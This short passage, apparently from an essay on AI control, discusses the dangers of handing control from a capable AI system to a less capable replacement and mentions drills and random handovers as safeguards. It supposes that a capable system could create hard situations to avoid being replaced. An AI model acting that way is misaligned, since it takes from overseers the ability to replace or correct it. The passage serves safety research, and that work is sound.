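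Handing over control can be dangerous too. If a car is heading for a wall, stopping the driving system is not enough, because something else has to steer. A less capable replacement may also be unable to manage a situation that a very capable system has created, and the capable system could create such situations to avoid being replaced. Google DeepMind suggests regular drills in which the replacement takes over. The random handovers in Ebtekar and Cohen's design would provide some of this practice, but mostly in familiar conditions, where taking over is easiest.
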